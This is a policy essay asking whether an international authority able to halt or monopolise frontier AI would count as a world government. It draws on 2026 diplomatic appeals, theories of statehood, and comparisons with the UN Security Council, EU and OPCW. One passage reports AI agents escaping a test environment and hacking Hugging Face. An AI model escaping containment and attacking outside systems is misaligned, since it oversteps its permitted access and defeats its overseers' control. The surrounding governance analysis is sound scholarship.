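# Would an international body able to stop or monopolise frontier AI be a world government?

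## What an international body would have to do about AI, and who calls it world government

Some researchers, campaigners and politicians want an international body to keep the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under control. The modest proposals are for an agency that would set safety standards and check whether companies meet them. The ambitious ones are for an authority that could stop anyone in the world from building a dangerous system, or that would build such systems itself and forbid everyone else to. Opponents answer that such an authority would be a world government, even if its founders called it an agency or a commission. By world government they mean a body with final authority and a monopoly on legitimate organised force over the whole world.

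### The danger such a body would address

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly all the intellectual work people can do. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people in nearly every field. However, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States would use "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), he signed an order to that effect a week later. American officials who speak of superintelligence may therefore simply mean AI.

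Developers train these systems with software that adjusts an enormous number of internal values, a little at a time, until the system performs well. Training compute is the amount of calculation this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic such as an addition. People who want to police AI are interested in compute because a large training run needs many advanced chips, which few firms can make. The Indian Express' *Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, an opinion column, proposes that developers give advance notice of large training runs and that models above an agreed compute threshold undergo independent tests before release. Compute is only a stand-in for danger, though. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less calculation, so a fixed threshold will let more capable models through each year.

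The acute risk period is the time during which someone could build AI that causes an irreversible catastrophe and nothing reliably stops them. Securing the exit means ending that period safely. A pause alone does not do this, because the danger would return when the pause lapsed and laboratories resumed their work. Either the prevention has to last, or someone has to learn how to build very capable AI safely and how to protect the world from people who build it carelessly.

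People disagree about how near such a catastrophe is. In July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a repository of AI software. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, which reports the break-in, also says that Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at the rival developer Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing the human race by the end of the decade above 10 per cent. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, describes a UN scientific report that warns of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm. Trump ridiculed such warnings in his speech and likened them to past warnings about the climate. The Hugging Face break-in shows that developers can lose control of their systems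 during a test, but it was far less serious than a catastrophe that nobody can reverse, and Hubinger's figure is a personal judgement.

### Why one company or one country might not be enough

A company can stop its own work but not its rivals'. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an essay on 12 September urging the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with him. According to The Indian Express, Amodei promised that Anthropic would give independent evaluators permanent access even if no other company did, but he asked the industry as a whole to slow down. This is roughly what one would expect from a firm that fears careless competitors, because one of them would take the lead if it dropped out. It would also suit a firm that wants rules its smaller rivals cannot afford, and some observers suspect that Anthropic does.

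Countries can do more, since they can pass laws. In *Statement*, Aguirre (2026), speaking for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning think tank, wants every country to license AI development, halt work on the most dangerous capabilities and shut companies that fail basic safety requirements out of its market. Foreign developers that want customers in a country would then have to obey its rules, but the threat of exclusion would not constrain a developer that sells only in its own country or a government that builds AI for its own army. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the Security Council on 23 September that its members face a threat that "none can contain alone", according to The Korea Times' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

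This does not mean that every state has to join a single body. UN Secretary-General António Guterres says the capacity to weaponise AI lies with two countries and a limited number of companies, dpa-AFX reports. If equally few can build catastrophic AI, an agreement between Washington and Beijing might be enough for a while. The two governments have already discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. An agreement between them would weaken as chips and methods spread, and nobody knows how fast that will happen.

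A single country might also hope to get far enough ahead in AI to stop everyone else. Trump describes AI as a race that one side will win, but he makes fun of the danger and does not present winning as a way to end it. Rivals would have strong reasons to resist a country that tried this. If it succeeded, its government would have the same power over the rest of the world that critics fear in an international body, and other countries would have no representation in that government.

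### Halting AI, or building it alone

States could ask an ambitious international body to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, which would make it a halting body. Its staff would have to decide which projects are dangerous, find them, and make their owners stop, including owners whose governments object. ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators, demands in its *Campaign Statement* that Canada negotiate a "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligent AI. A year earlier, in September 2025, more than 200 signatories, including ten Nobel Prize winners, asked governments for international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026, Transformer reported in *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. Someone would have to enforce a prohibition, and published draft treaties discuss who that would be.

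States could instead give the body the exclusive right to build the most advanced AI, in the hope of gaining the technology's benefits without a race. To keep its monopoly, the body would have to stop everyone else from building such AI, just as a halting body would, and it would also own the most powerful technology in the world. So if halting AI everywhere requires a world government, a monopoly does too. The reverse does not hold, because fears about what the owner of a superintelligence might do with it don't apply to a halting body that builds nothing.

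Governments can also develop AI jointly without a monopoly. A memo presented by Uppsala University (2026) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their compute, energy, talent and data to build competitive frontier models. The partners would gain some independence from foreign suppliers, but they would have no power to stop anyone else, and their project would add another competitor.

### The appeals and refusals of autumn 2026

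On 21 September 2026 the Prime Minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the President of Finland, Alexander Stubb, launched a joint appeal. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), carries 22 names but represents 20 countries, because two of the signatories are Finnish and one is Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission. The Finnish-language press release from Stubb's office, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives 20. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, and the Future of Life Institute counted 22. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign.

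The signatories ask UN member states to "explore" founding an international institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments once AI systems reach certain levels of capability. Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which oversees nuclear safety and non-proliferation, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). An institution with these powers could call a meeting when a developer crossed a threshold, but could not order the developer to stop. Verification might become more intrusive, since inspectors would need access to data centres to know what happens inside them. The signatories do not specify who would carry out the verification or what rights they would have. The appeal is not binding, founds no agency and specifies no thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for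 global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out. The signatories also do not explicitly ask for a slowdown.

Trump told the General Assembly the next day that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On 23 September Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the Security Council that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control of superintelligence", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*. The newspaper also paraphrases him as rejecting "any international oversight", which goes further than the quotation. The headline of Roytburg (2026), *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, stretches Trump's phrase in a similar way. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN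 Security Council*, Kratsios said that his government supports international dialogue on emerging technologies. He objected to a "global regulator" and warned against letting dialogue "drift towards global governance".

Those two phrases mean different things, and neither means world government. Global governance is the rules and institutions that settle problems between states without a government above them, and much of it already exists. A global regulator would probably need supranational authority, which is the right to make decisions that bind states even when they disagree. A world government would also need the force to back up its decisions. Kratsios's speech connects the two phrases through the idea that Americans' own representatives should make the rules for Americans, and that any authority above those representatives takes this away.

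Other speakers at the same meeting asked for more, though their requests all fall well short of a body that could halt frontier AI. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports that China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms, and that the French foreign minister wanted an international framework to regulate the technology. Amodei asked for agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious incidents. States can agree to all of these measures without submitting to a higher authority.

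France followed with its own appeal, the Paris Call of 9 November. Developers who sign it agree to disclose known risks and provide a means of interrupting their models, according to Libnanews (2026). Under these commitments, each company keeps control over interrupting its own models. Developers' evaluations should cover malicious use and loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public directory. Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the seven companies that took part. The French presidency announced no timetable or sanctions. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models.

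Later that month the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Guterres asked member states to begin discussions on a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework" and said the aim was not to stop innovation. His request gives nobody any power. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, offered the firmest idea about enforcement. He said in a video message that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call, and argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain access to markets. The states that control the markets would impose that sanction, much as in Aguirre's plan.

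None of these appeals would create a body that could sensibly be called a world government. Kratsios's word "drift" suggests a more careful version of the complaint, in which a forum for talks becomes a standard-setter and eventually a regulator. The UN's record on cyber security is some evidence against it. According to the Indian Express, a UN group of experts first met on the subject in 2004 and produced eleven norms of state behaviour in 2015, which are still voluntary. This is a single case, and few of the governments involved thought that human survival depended on the outcome. A government that came to believe this about AI might hand over powers much faster.

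### Three questions in one

Calling a proposal "globalist" tends to settle several matters at once, and they are easier to judge apart.

Whether a body able to halt or monopolise frontier AI worldwide would be a world government depends on what counts as a world government and how much power the task requires. Answering the question doesn't require an opinion on how dangerous AI is.

Meeting the definition of a world government would not by itself make such a body bad. It might be tolerable if courts and elections restrained it. A body that fell short of the definition might still be frightening if it controlled one decisive technology and answered to nobody.

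Someone can think a world government very bad and still prefer it to a serious chance of extinction. Kratsios told the Council that there is "not a reason to pause", and if he is right, even a mild global regulator would do some harm and little good. Aguirre thinks there is every reason to halt the most dangerous work, but he asks national governments to do it, so he and the supporters of an international halting body disagree about whether separate countries can do it. Guterres sees a danger in leaving things as they are. He said in Bridgetown that power is now passing from states "to a small number of companies and persons", and people who reject an international body because they fear concentrated power have to consider this concentration too.

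## What counts as a world government

A world state is a state whose territory is the whole world, so its definition depends on what a state is. The best-known definition comes from the German sociologist Max Weber, who argued in *Politics as a Vocation* (1919) that a state is a community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. Writers on world government often assume this definition without discussing it, though it leaves much unspecified.

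### Who may use force

Weber defined the state by its means because he thought nobody could define it by its ends. An agency's stated purpose therefore has no bearing on whether it is a state. An agency with a narrow and benign task would still be a world state if it had final authority over the use of force everywhere, and no agency would be one without that authority, however grand its purpose.

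In Weber's view, a state keeps its monopoly on force even when private people use force, provided they do so only as far as the state permits. A security guard may hold a thief, for example, and someone under attack may hit back. By the same reasoning, a world state would not have to disarm every country, as long as national armies fought only with its permission.

"Legitimate" here means that people regard the force as rightful, whether or not it is. Weber listed three grounds for this belief: tradition, devotion to an extraordinary leader, and belief in the legality of the rules. A dictatorship can therefore be a state if people regard its force as rightful. This definition excludes a gang that holds a town by terror alone, although Weber did not specify how many of the townspeople would have to accept the gang's rule for it to count as a state.

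### Who decides when the rules run out

It is harder to tell who holds the monopoly in a crisis, when somebody has to act and the constitution gives no clear answer. The German legal theorist Carl Schmitt, who later joined the Nazi party, based his account of sovereignty on such crises. "Sovereign is he who decides on the exception," he wrote in 1922. Philosophy Now's *Carl Schmitt* places this line at the centre of his thought.

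The political scientist Alexander Wendt combines Schmitt's idea with Weber's in *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary* (2015). Everyday politics follows rules and institutions, such as the US Constitution and Congress, but Wendt thinks sovereignty over force belongs to whoever can decide that someone is an enemy of the state and may therefore be killed. He places that sovereignty in the US executive branch. Some 190 governments each hold this power, and each is the judge in its own case. When the United States decided that the Iraqi regime was a threat and invaded, the Iraqis who suffered had no higher authority to turn to.

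Schmitt's addition changes whether some bodies count as world governments. Suppose every government signed a treaty that reserved war to a world council, but kept the right to act alone in any emergency it declared. The council would have a monopoly on legitimate force on paper, but each government would still be sovereign in practice because it would decide when the treaty stopped applying. Conversely, a council with a short list of powers might be sovereign over much more than the list covered if it alone decided what counted as an emergency and nobody could overrule it.

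Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable, and he chose this demanding definition because a looser one would have made that claim too easy to establish. If we use it to test the accusation that a body is a world government, its strictness favours the body, because fewer bodies will meet it.

### Wendt's three conditions

*Why a World State Is Inevitable* (Wendt 2003) breaks statehood into four features. First, the people who control organised violence always act as a team. Second, those subject to their power accept it as right. Third, the state has an exclusive right to enforce the law. Fourth, its members think of themselves as a "we" and set aside their private judgement for the group's sake, which lets the state act as a single agent. For these features to hold over the whole planet, world politics would have to change in three ways.

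A world state would need three things. The first is a universal security community, in which countries no longer routinely see one another as physical threats and expect to settle their disputes peacefully, as France and Germany do today but India and Pakistan do not. The second is universal collective security, so that if someone did resort to violence, every other member would treat a threat to one as a threat to all. The third is universal supranational authority over organised violence, exercised through a procedure that the world's people accept as rightful. Governments would have to give up their sovereignty over security, and the world state could compel them to cooperate.

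The requirement for a security community seems the most questionable of these. Many existing countries contain groups that fear each other and arm themselves against each other, yet people still call those countries states. If the great powers submitted to a world authority but kept their missiles aimed at each other, that authority would not meet Wendt's definition, though it might still do most of what opponents of world government fear.

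Wendt does not think a world state needs its own army or a single executive. A UN army might help, but national forces could do the enforcing under something like a subcontract, perhaps as in NATO, provided that some structure could command and enforce a collective response. He distinguishes a world state from a world "government" in the sense of a unitary actor with one person at the top whose decisions are final. He would accept broad public deliberation, as long as it produced binding choices. Countries could also keep control of their own taxes, schools and culture.

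So a loose body might qualify, but it is not clear how loose it could be. Besides NATO, Wendt compares national armies under a world state to the police forces and national guards of the fifty American states, which have less freedom to refuse. NATO's members decide for themselves what to contribute when someone attacks an ally. If an American governor refused to lend the national guard, the president could call it into federal service, and also commands a much larger army. Since Wendt wants cooperation to be mandatory, the American comparison fits his definition better. A world authority without troops of its own would need enough loyal national armies to overpower a disloyal one, and the strongest army would be the hardest to overpower. Wendt concedes that nobody can force the United States to join, but he expects great powers to join eventually because they want others to recognise them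 freely. His loose world state would therefore depend on its members' loyalty, while an ordinary state can use its own soldiers if loyalty fails.

A world government can also do without an executive only up to a point. A committee or an assembly can be sovereign in Schmitt's sense, but only if it can reach decisions in the emergencies that divide its members most. Majority voting makes this possible. If every member has to agree, the assembly will fail to decide in some emergencies, leaving the choice to individual governments.

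### Statehood by degrees

William Scheuerman (2018), in *Some Skepticism About World Government-Skepticism*, doubts that Weber's definition should be the standard. Weber intended it as an ideal type, a deliberately pure model that no real state was likely to match fully. Real states often control violence incompletely, and large parts of their populations may question their right to rule.

Scheuerman prefers the term "stateness", which he takes from a 1968 essay by the political scientist J. P. Nettl. Nettl treats a state as a set of features, including control over coercion, the capacity to raise taxes, and a bureaucracy, each of which can be present to a greater or lesser degree. A state also enforces law, pursues the goals of a society, and represents its members, more or less capably. How many of the features it needs to perform these functions, and in what combination, varies with political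 and cultural circumstances.

If statehood comes in degrees, some of it may already exist at the global level. *Introduction* (Albert, Harste and colleagues, 2012), an essay on the future of the world state, suggests that the structures of global governance, together with a global public sphere and global constitutionalism, could amount to early forms of world statehood. *Networked statehood* (Golia and Teubner, 2021) describes a network, including states and international organisations, that fulfils the functions of statehood globally, but argues that a world state will probably never exist. The disagreement seems to be largely about the word "state". Wendt anticipated it when he warned that anyone who relaxed the requirement of a monopoly on force might find that a world state already exists.

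If the United Nations and the World Trade Organization already make up a world state to some degree, a new agency would only add to something people have lived with for decades. A critic who uses "world government" as an accusation therefore needs a threshold, such as Weber's monopoly on the legitimate use of force.

Nettl's approach better describes what changes as an agency approaches the threshold, acquiring inspectors, then the right to impose fines, and eventually troops. It also makes it harder for an agency's defenders to dismiss concerns by pointing to one standard feature of a state that the agency lacks, since it may still have the features that make people afraid of states. It therefore seems best to describe a body feature by feature, as Nettl would, and to call it a "world state" only if it reaches Weber's monopoly.

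### Global governance, hegemony, federation and the singleton

Global governance, which Kratsios warned the Security Council against, is weaker than a world state and is also a very vague idea. Scheuerman quotes an influential definition by James Rosenau that covers systems of rule "from the family to the international organization" if they have effects across borders, so almost any organised activity might count. This vagueness lets writers ask for state-like powers without admitting it. The philosopher Thomas Pogge, for instance, rejects a world state in favour of a loose global federation, but he also wants to put weapons of mass destruction under global control. Scheuerman points out that such proposals would give global institutions substantial coercive power, which is a standard trait of a state.

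A hegemonic power is a country strong enough to lead or bully the others without governing them. The others keep their armies and the right to decide when to fight, though they may suffer heavily for using that right. If a hegemon took full control, it would have an empire, and Wendt does not automatically count an empire as a state. He classes "despotic empires" with armed gangs, as groups that hold their monopoly through violence and coercion alone.

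"Federation" can mean an association of free states or a single state. In 1795 Immanuel Kant proposed a federation that would protect the freedom of each member state and would not seek any power like that of a state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* explains that he distinguished it from an "international state". Switzerland and the United States are also federations, but both are states. A plan that the Abbé de Saint-Pierre published in 1713 shows how close the first kind of federation can come to the second. The princes of Europe would form an alliance that none of them could revoke, a permanent congress would judge their disputes, and all of them would take up arms against any member that disregarded its decisions. A state that refused to help would face war under this plan, whereas Kant's would leave it free to refuse.

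The singleton is a broader idea than any of these. *What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines it as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The agency could prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it would have effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine could each be a singleton. Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include a universal, self-enforcing moral code. He describes world government as only one type of singleton.

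A world state might also fail to be a singleton. If it depended on national armies, a revolt could bring it down, so it could not prevent every threat to its supremacy. Bostrom adds that a government of the Earth would not qualify if there were independent space colonies within reach. He uses the older term less strictly, describing the League of Nations and the United Nations as attempts at "limited forms of world government". Neither came close to Weber's monopoly, so even careful writers apply the phrase to bodies with very different amounts of power.

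### Six tests

These definitions suggest six questions to ask about any international body. The list is this report's own, and none of the authors above proposes it.

1. Does the body rule on one subject or on any? Here the definitions conflict. John Rawls, whom Scheuerman quotes, took world government to mean a unified regime with the legal powers that central governments normally exercise, which rules out a one-subject agency. Wendt's world state could leave everything except organised violence to individual countries.
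2. Can it enlarge its own powers? A body that needs its members' consent for every new power cannot settle the emergencies that its founders failed to foresee, and on Schmitt's account it is not sovereign.
3. Does it have force of its own or borrow that of states? Weber's monopoly is compatible with borrowing, so much depends on whether the lenders can refuse.
4. Does it command individuals directly? Thomas Hobbes described sovereignty as supreme coercive authority over a population, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A body that can give orders only to governments needs them to reach anybody else.
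5. Does it bind everyone, members or not? World government means a common authority over all of humankind, and an organisation that binds only those who joined leaves the rest outside.
6. Can members withdraw? If they can leave without serious penalty, their obedience remains voluntary in the end.

Adding up the answers would be a mistake. For Wendt, a body that could not make an unwilling great power obey would not be a world state, however many of the other tests it passed. A narrow scope would not disqualify a body if its single subject were organised violence. The tests also leave out legitimacy, since they measure power and not whether people accept it as rightful.

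The table applies them to four hard cases: the UN Security Council when it acts under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which deals with threats to peace; the European Union; the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the worldwide ban on those weapons; and an imaginary state strong enough to overrule all the others.

| Test | Security Council, Chapter VII | European Union | OPCW | Single dominant state |
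|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Peace and security, broadly read | Many subjects, set by treaty | Chemical weapons | Any |
| 2. Control over its own powers | Partial: decides what threatens peace | Little: new powers need members' consent | Little: members can vote for new tasks within the treaty | Yes |
| 3. Force | Borrows it; states can refuse | Borrows nearly all of it | None | Its own |
| 4. Reach to individuals | Mostly through states | Direct in law | Through national laws | Direct where it chooses |
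| 5. Universality | Almost complete | Members only, with effects on outsiders | Members only, with nearly all states inside | As far as its power extends |
| 6. Freedom to withdraw | No clause on withdrawal | Yes | Yes, with 90 days' notice | Nothing to withdraw from |

### The Security Council and the veto

On paper, the Security Council comes close to a world state. It decides for itself whether a situation threatens the peace, and it can impose sanctions or authorise war in response. UN members have promised in the Charter to carry out its decisions. The Charter also requires the organisation to ensure that non-members act in line with its principles, as far as necessary for peace. It has no withdrawal clause, though Indonesia left in 1965 and returned the following year. The Council has also acted against individuals, by ordering asset freezes on named people and by setting up criminal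 tribunals for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda.

The Council has no army, however. Under the Charter, governments were to place forces at its disposal through special agreements, but they never concluded any. In practice the Council authorises force and willing states do the fighting. Wendt regards the habit of seeking this authorisation, as in the Gulf War, Bosnia and Libya, as an early form of collective authority over violence. He admits that the wars over Kosovo and Iraq do not fit the pattern.

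The veto is a deeper obstacle than the lack of troops. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States can each block a decision, so the Security Council can't act against any of them or against a state that one of them chooses to protect. In a crisis between great powers, each decides for itself when to suspend the normal rules. Wendt considers unauthorised violence by great powers to be the key problem for any arrangement short of a world state, and the Council does not solve it. Abolishing the veto would remove the legal obstacle but would not by itself give the Council the means to make the United States or China obey.

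### The European Union and the reach of law

The European Union reaches further into ordinary life than the Council does. Its law gives individuals rights that national courts must uphold, even when those rights conflict with national statutes, and the European Commission can fine a company without going through the company's government. The Union shows that a body can command individuals directly with very little force of its own. It has a border agency with some armed officers, but national police and courts do nearly all of the enforcing.

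In 2003 Wendt thought the European Union was not far from meeting the requirements of a state at the regional level, and that a completed version extended to the globe would be a world state. In 2015 he observed that members had given up less control over their armed forces and national security than over anything else. His definition centres on organised violence, so the later remark counts heavily against the earlier one. The Union comes much closer to qualifying on Nettl's view, because it makes law, pursues common goals and has an elected parliament.

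The European Union also lets its members leave, which makes it less like a state than a federation that would go to war to keep them. Britain left in 2020 after years of quarrelling, and no other member threatened to keep it in by force. When eleven southern states tried to leave the American union in 1861, the federal government fought a war to stop them.

### The OPCW and a worldwide ban

Of the four, the OPCW is the closest to the agencies many people have in mind for dangerous technologies. It inspects chemical plants and checks that governments destroy their chemical weapons. Nobody seriously calls it a world government. It deals with one subject and relies on its members to pass the criminal laws that bind individuals. If a member breaks the rules, the OPCW can restrict its membership rights and refer grave cases to the UN, where any permanent member of the Security Council can veto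 action by the Council.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) suggests that a nearly universal ban with intrusive inspections does not have to amount to a world state. But the ban is incomplete, since Egypt, Israel and North Korea are not parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention. Any member may ask for a surprise inspection of a site in another member's territory, but none did in the treaty's first quarter-century. The OPCW has never had to stop a great power that was openly determined to build the forbidden weapons, so we can't learn from its record how much force that would take.

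The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is also a small example of how an agency can grow. In 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, over Russia's objections, to give it the new task of identifying who was responsible for chemical attacks, without amending the treaty. The organisation did not expand its own powers, because its members took the vote, but it gained the task even though 24 governments had voted against it.

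### A dominant state and the question of right

The dominant state scores highest. It can take up any subject, widen its own powers, and use its own troops against anyone, and the countries under it can't withdraw because they aren't members. By Weber's and Wendt's definitions, it is still not a world state unless people accept its rule as rightful. A body that has the power of a world government, but neither the title nor a recognised right to that power, is a de facto world government. People who fear a world government may well find this case the worst, so it would be odd to count its lack of legitimacy in its favour.

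Wendt doubts that anyone else could take over the world if the United States could not do it with the military superiority it had in 2015. His argument is reasonable for familiar kinds of power, but American power in 2015 is a poor guide to what a decisive technological lead would allow. Bostrom thinks an agency that gained such a lead through a breakthrough in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up.

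A government can also gain legitimacy after it takes power. Many states began as conquests, and one of Weber's three grounds for obedience is tradition. An empire that began as a de facto world government might therefore become a world state in the full sense, without any change in its powers, if its subjects' descendants came to regard it as rightful.

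## The argument that stopping AI everywhere takes a world state

The Security Council can't act against its own permanent members, and the OPCW has never had to stop a great power that was determined to build a forbidden weapon. Critics of a pause in AI development think that a body able to stop AI everywhere would need the strength these organisations lack, and that this strength would make it a world government. They rarely spell out the steps in between. In full, the argument runs:

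1. The acute risk period ends only if nobody anywhere can build dangerous AI without permission.
2. To guarantee that, a body must be able to overrule the strongest state.
3. A body that can overrule the strongest state on one matter can do so on any matter.
4. A body that can prevail on any matter is a world state.

If all four premises are true, any body that ends the acute risk period is a world state, whether it is a halting body or a sole-developer body.

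The strength of the argument depends largely on the word "guarantee". Governments accept many arrangements that only make disasters unlikely, and no police force can promise that there will be no murders. A defender of the argument can reply that a single failure with AI might be irreversible. But a world state could not offer a guarantee either, because its inspectors might miss a hidden laboratory. The fair comparison is between the risks that would remain under a world state and under a weaker arrangement.

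### Who makes the argument

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett writes in *The possibility of an indefinite pause* (2023) that a long enough pause on AI would need strong global coordination and "probably a world government". He compares a country that breaks the pause to a tax haven. Governments would collect more if they all kept taxes on capital high, but a country that undercuts the rest attracts their money, so tax havens have survived several attempts to get rid of them. A country that broke an AI pause would gain far more than a tax haven does, and Barnett thinks it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade. He adds that founding a world government might mean war with countries that refused to join.

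In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, the machine-learning researcher Nora Belrose refers readers to Barnett's essay and argues that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause would "unacceptably increase the risk of permanent global tyranny". The economist Robin Hanson extends the argument to much milder rules in *AI Pause Regs Look Risky*. He thinks even a regime that only managed who could make the most powerful AIs, and how, would "in effect require a world government". He argues that many nations would soon have to obey such a regime, whereas the world has so far given global regulators little more than "powers to scold or nudge".

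Barnett and Hanson both defend the first two premises, giving reasons for thinking that an international body would have to force nations to comply. But they take the last two for granted, calling such a body a world government without explaining why the power to force nations to comply on AI would be a power to govern them in general. In the 1940s, some writers made a similar leap from the atomic bomb to world government.

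### Delay, and the small number of developers

A country can't protect itself from dangerous AI just by stopping its own companies. Brookings' *The Problems with a Moratorium on Training Large AI Systems* points out that an American moratorium "would have no force internationally", because governments and companies elsewhere would carry on. Brookings treats this as a reason not to have a moratorium, but if the danger is real, it is equally a reason to want a worldwide one.

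Still, prevention may not have to last forever. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that the world has managed the spread of nuclear weapons fairly well for eighty years, and suggest that eighty years without superintelligence "might well be enough". Researchers could use that time to learn how to build superintelligence safely.

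This helps less than one might hope, because nobody could be free to build dangerous AI during the eighty years, so premise 1 would still hold. The world would need whatever body premise 2 calls for, though only for a limited time. It may also be hard to tell when the delay should end. Barnett expects governments to extend a temporary pause by default, since nobody knows how to prove that a new AI system is safe. He mentions Germany's three-month moratorium on nuclear energy in 2011, which became part of a programme to close every plant. Hanson adds that people mostly learn to control things by trying to control examples of them, so they might learn little about controlling powerful AI during years without it.

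However, Barnett's argument is about long pauses. He says he is quite uncertain about the costs and benefits of a brief one, and he links the need for a global police state to a ban lasting more than a few decades. If safety researchers needed only five or ten years, much of his argument that a pause requires a world government would not apply.

Stopping AI may also not require controlling everyone yet. Hanson reports that some supporters of regulation think a treaty between China and the United States would be enough for now, because only those two countries have big enough firms. So premise 1 seems roughly right, but two cooperative governments might be enough to satisfy it this year. Satisfying it later might take a far larger apparatus, as powerful AI becomes cheaper to build.

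### Whether states would comply without a superior

People who accept premise 2 often appeal to the history of nuclear weapons. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries were recognised nuclear powers when the Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more have since acquired the bomb. It credits American power with most of the restraint that did occur. Most of America's allies did not build nuclear weapons because they believed the United States would defend them, and Israel built its arsenal when American support was uncertain.

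If this history is right, a treaty needs someone powerful behind it. But here that was the United States, not a body above states, and it restrained its allies mainly by offering them protection. It kept its own bombs, and nobody overruled it. An AI ban would have to bind the strongest state as well, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty was not designed to do.

Yudkowsky and Soares think the strongest states would hold back out of fear for their own survival. They argue that if leaders understood that superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children, they would want a ban and help enforce it. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that a leader might gamble if he thought AI had a 95 per cent chance of bringing wealth and power and a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone.

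A government's decision to build depends heavily on how likely it thinks catastrophe is. Suppose it values the wealth and power it would gain at *G* and its country's survival at *L*, and puts the chance of catastrophe at *p*. If its rivals hold back, it will think the gamble worthwhile only when (1 − *p*) × *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. With *p* at 5 per cent, it will build unless it values survival at least 19 times as much as the wealth and power. With *p* at 95 per cent, it will build only if it values the wealth and power more than 19 times as much as survival, which hardly any leader would.

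But if the government expects its rivals to build anyway, holding back would no longer save it, so it might as well try to win. Even frightened governments therefore need to know what the others are doing. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* distinguishes restraints that require trust, such as a pause, from restraints that enforce themselves. A military that lets its own systems escalate without authorisation endangers itself first, so it has reason to prevent this whatever its enemies do. A pause on AI would enforce itself only if every capable government thought that building was close to suicide. Otherwise they would need inspections, though inspectors can report what they find without having authority over any government.

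A few governments might remain unconvinced. Yudkowsky and Soares want the alarmed powers to warn any such government that they will treat an attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to their lives, and will use military force if it persists. They imagine the United States, China, Russia, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom acting together. Such an alliance could probably coerce almost any country outside it without needing a world state. It is much less clear what would happen if the United States or China defected.

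### Stopping AI by controlling chips

Enforcers might not have to fight anyone if they could withhold the equipment. In *Pause For Thought*, Scott Alexander's account of a debate about pausing AI, the participants thought a successful pause would involve governments monitoring high-performance chips to enforce the ban on their own companies. Those governments would use chip export bans and ordinary diplomatic pressure against governments that stayed out.

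The supply chain for chips is unusually narrow. Manufacturers make all the best AI chips with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which project patterns of light onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML builds these machines. The campaign group PauseAI says in *Building the Pause Button* that the machines contain remote kill switches, mostly in case of an invasion of Taiwan, and that the Dutch government requires export permits for them. The Netherlands' hold over the world's chip-making has little to do with military force, since its army is modest.

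David Baldwin, in *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), argued that one country's dependence on another is best measured by what it would have to give up to go without what the other supplies. A country that can easily do without imported oil does not depend on it, however much it buys. By this measure, a ban on chip exports gives a lot of power over a country that can't make its own chips and little over one that can. China is trying to become self-sufficient in chips. An export ban also has no effect on chips a country already owns.

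The strongest state is a special case because it may control the supply itself. Washington pressed the Dutch government for years to restrict ASML's sales to China. If the United States decided to break an AI ban, its allies would have to withhold equipment from the country that protects them. They might do so, particularly if they were frightened, but chip controls are a less promising way to restrain the leading states than to restrain others.

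### States that police one another

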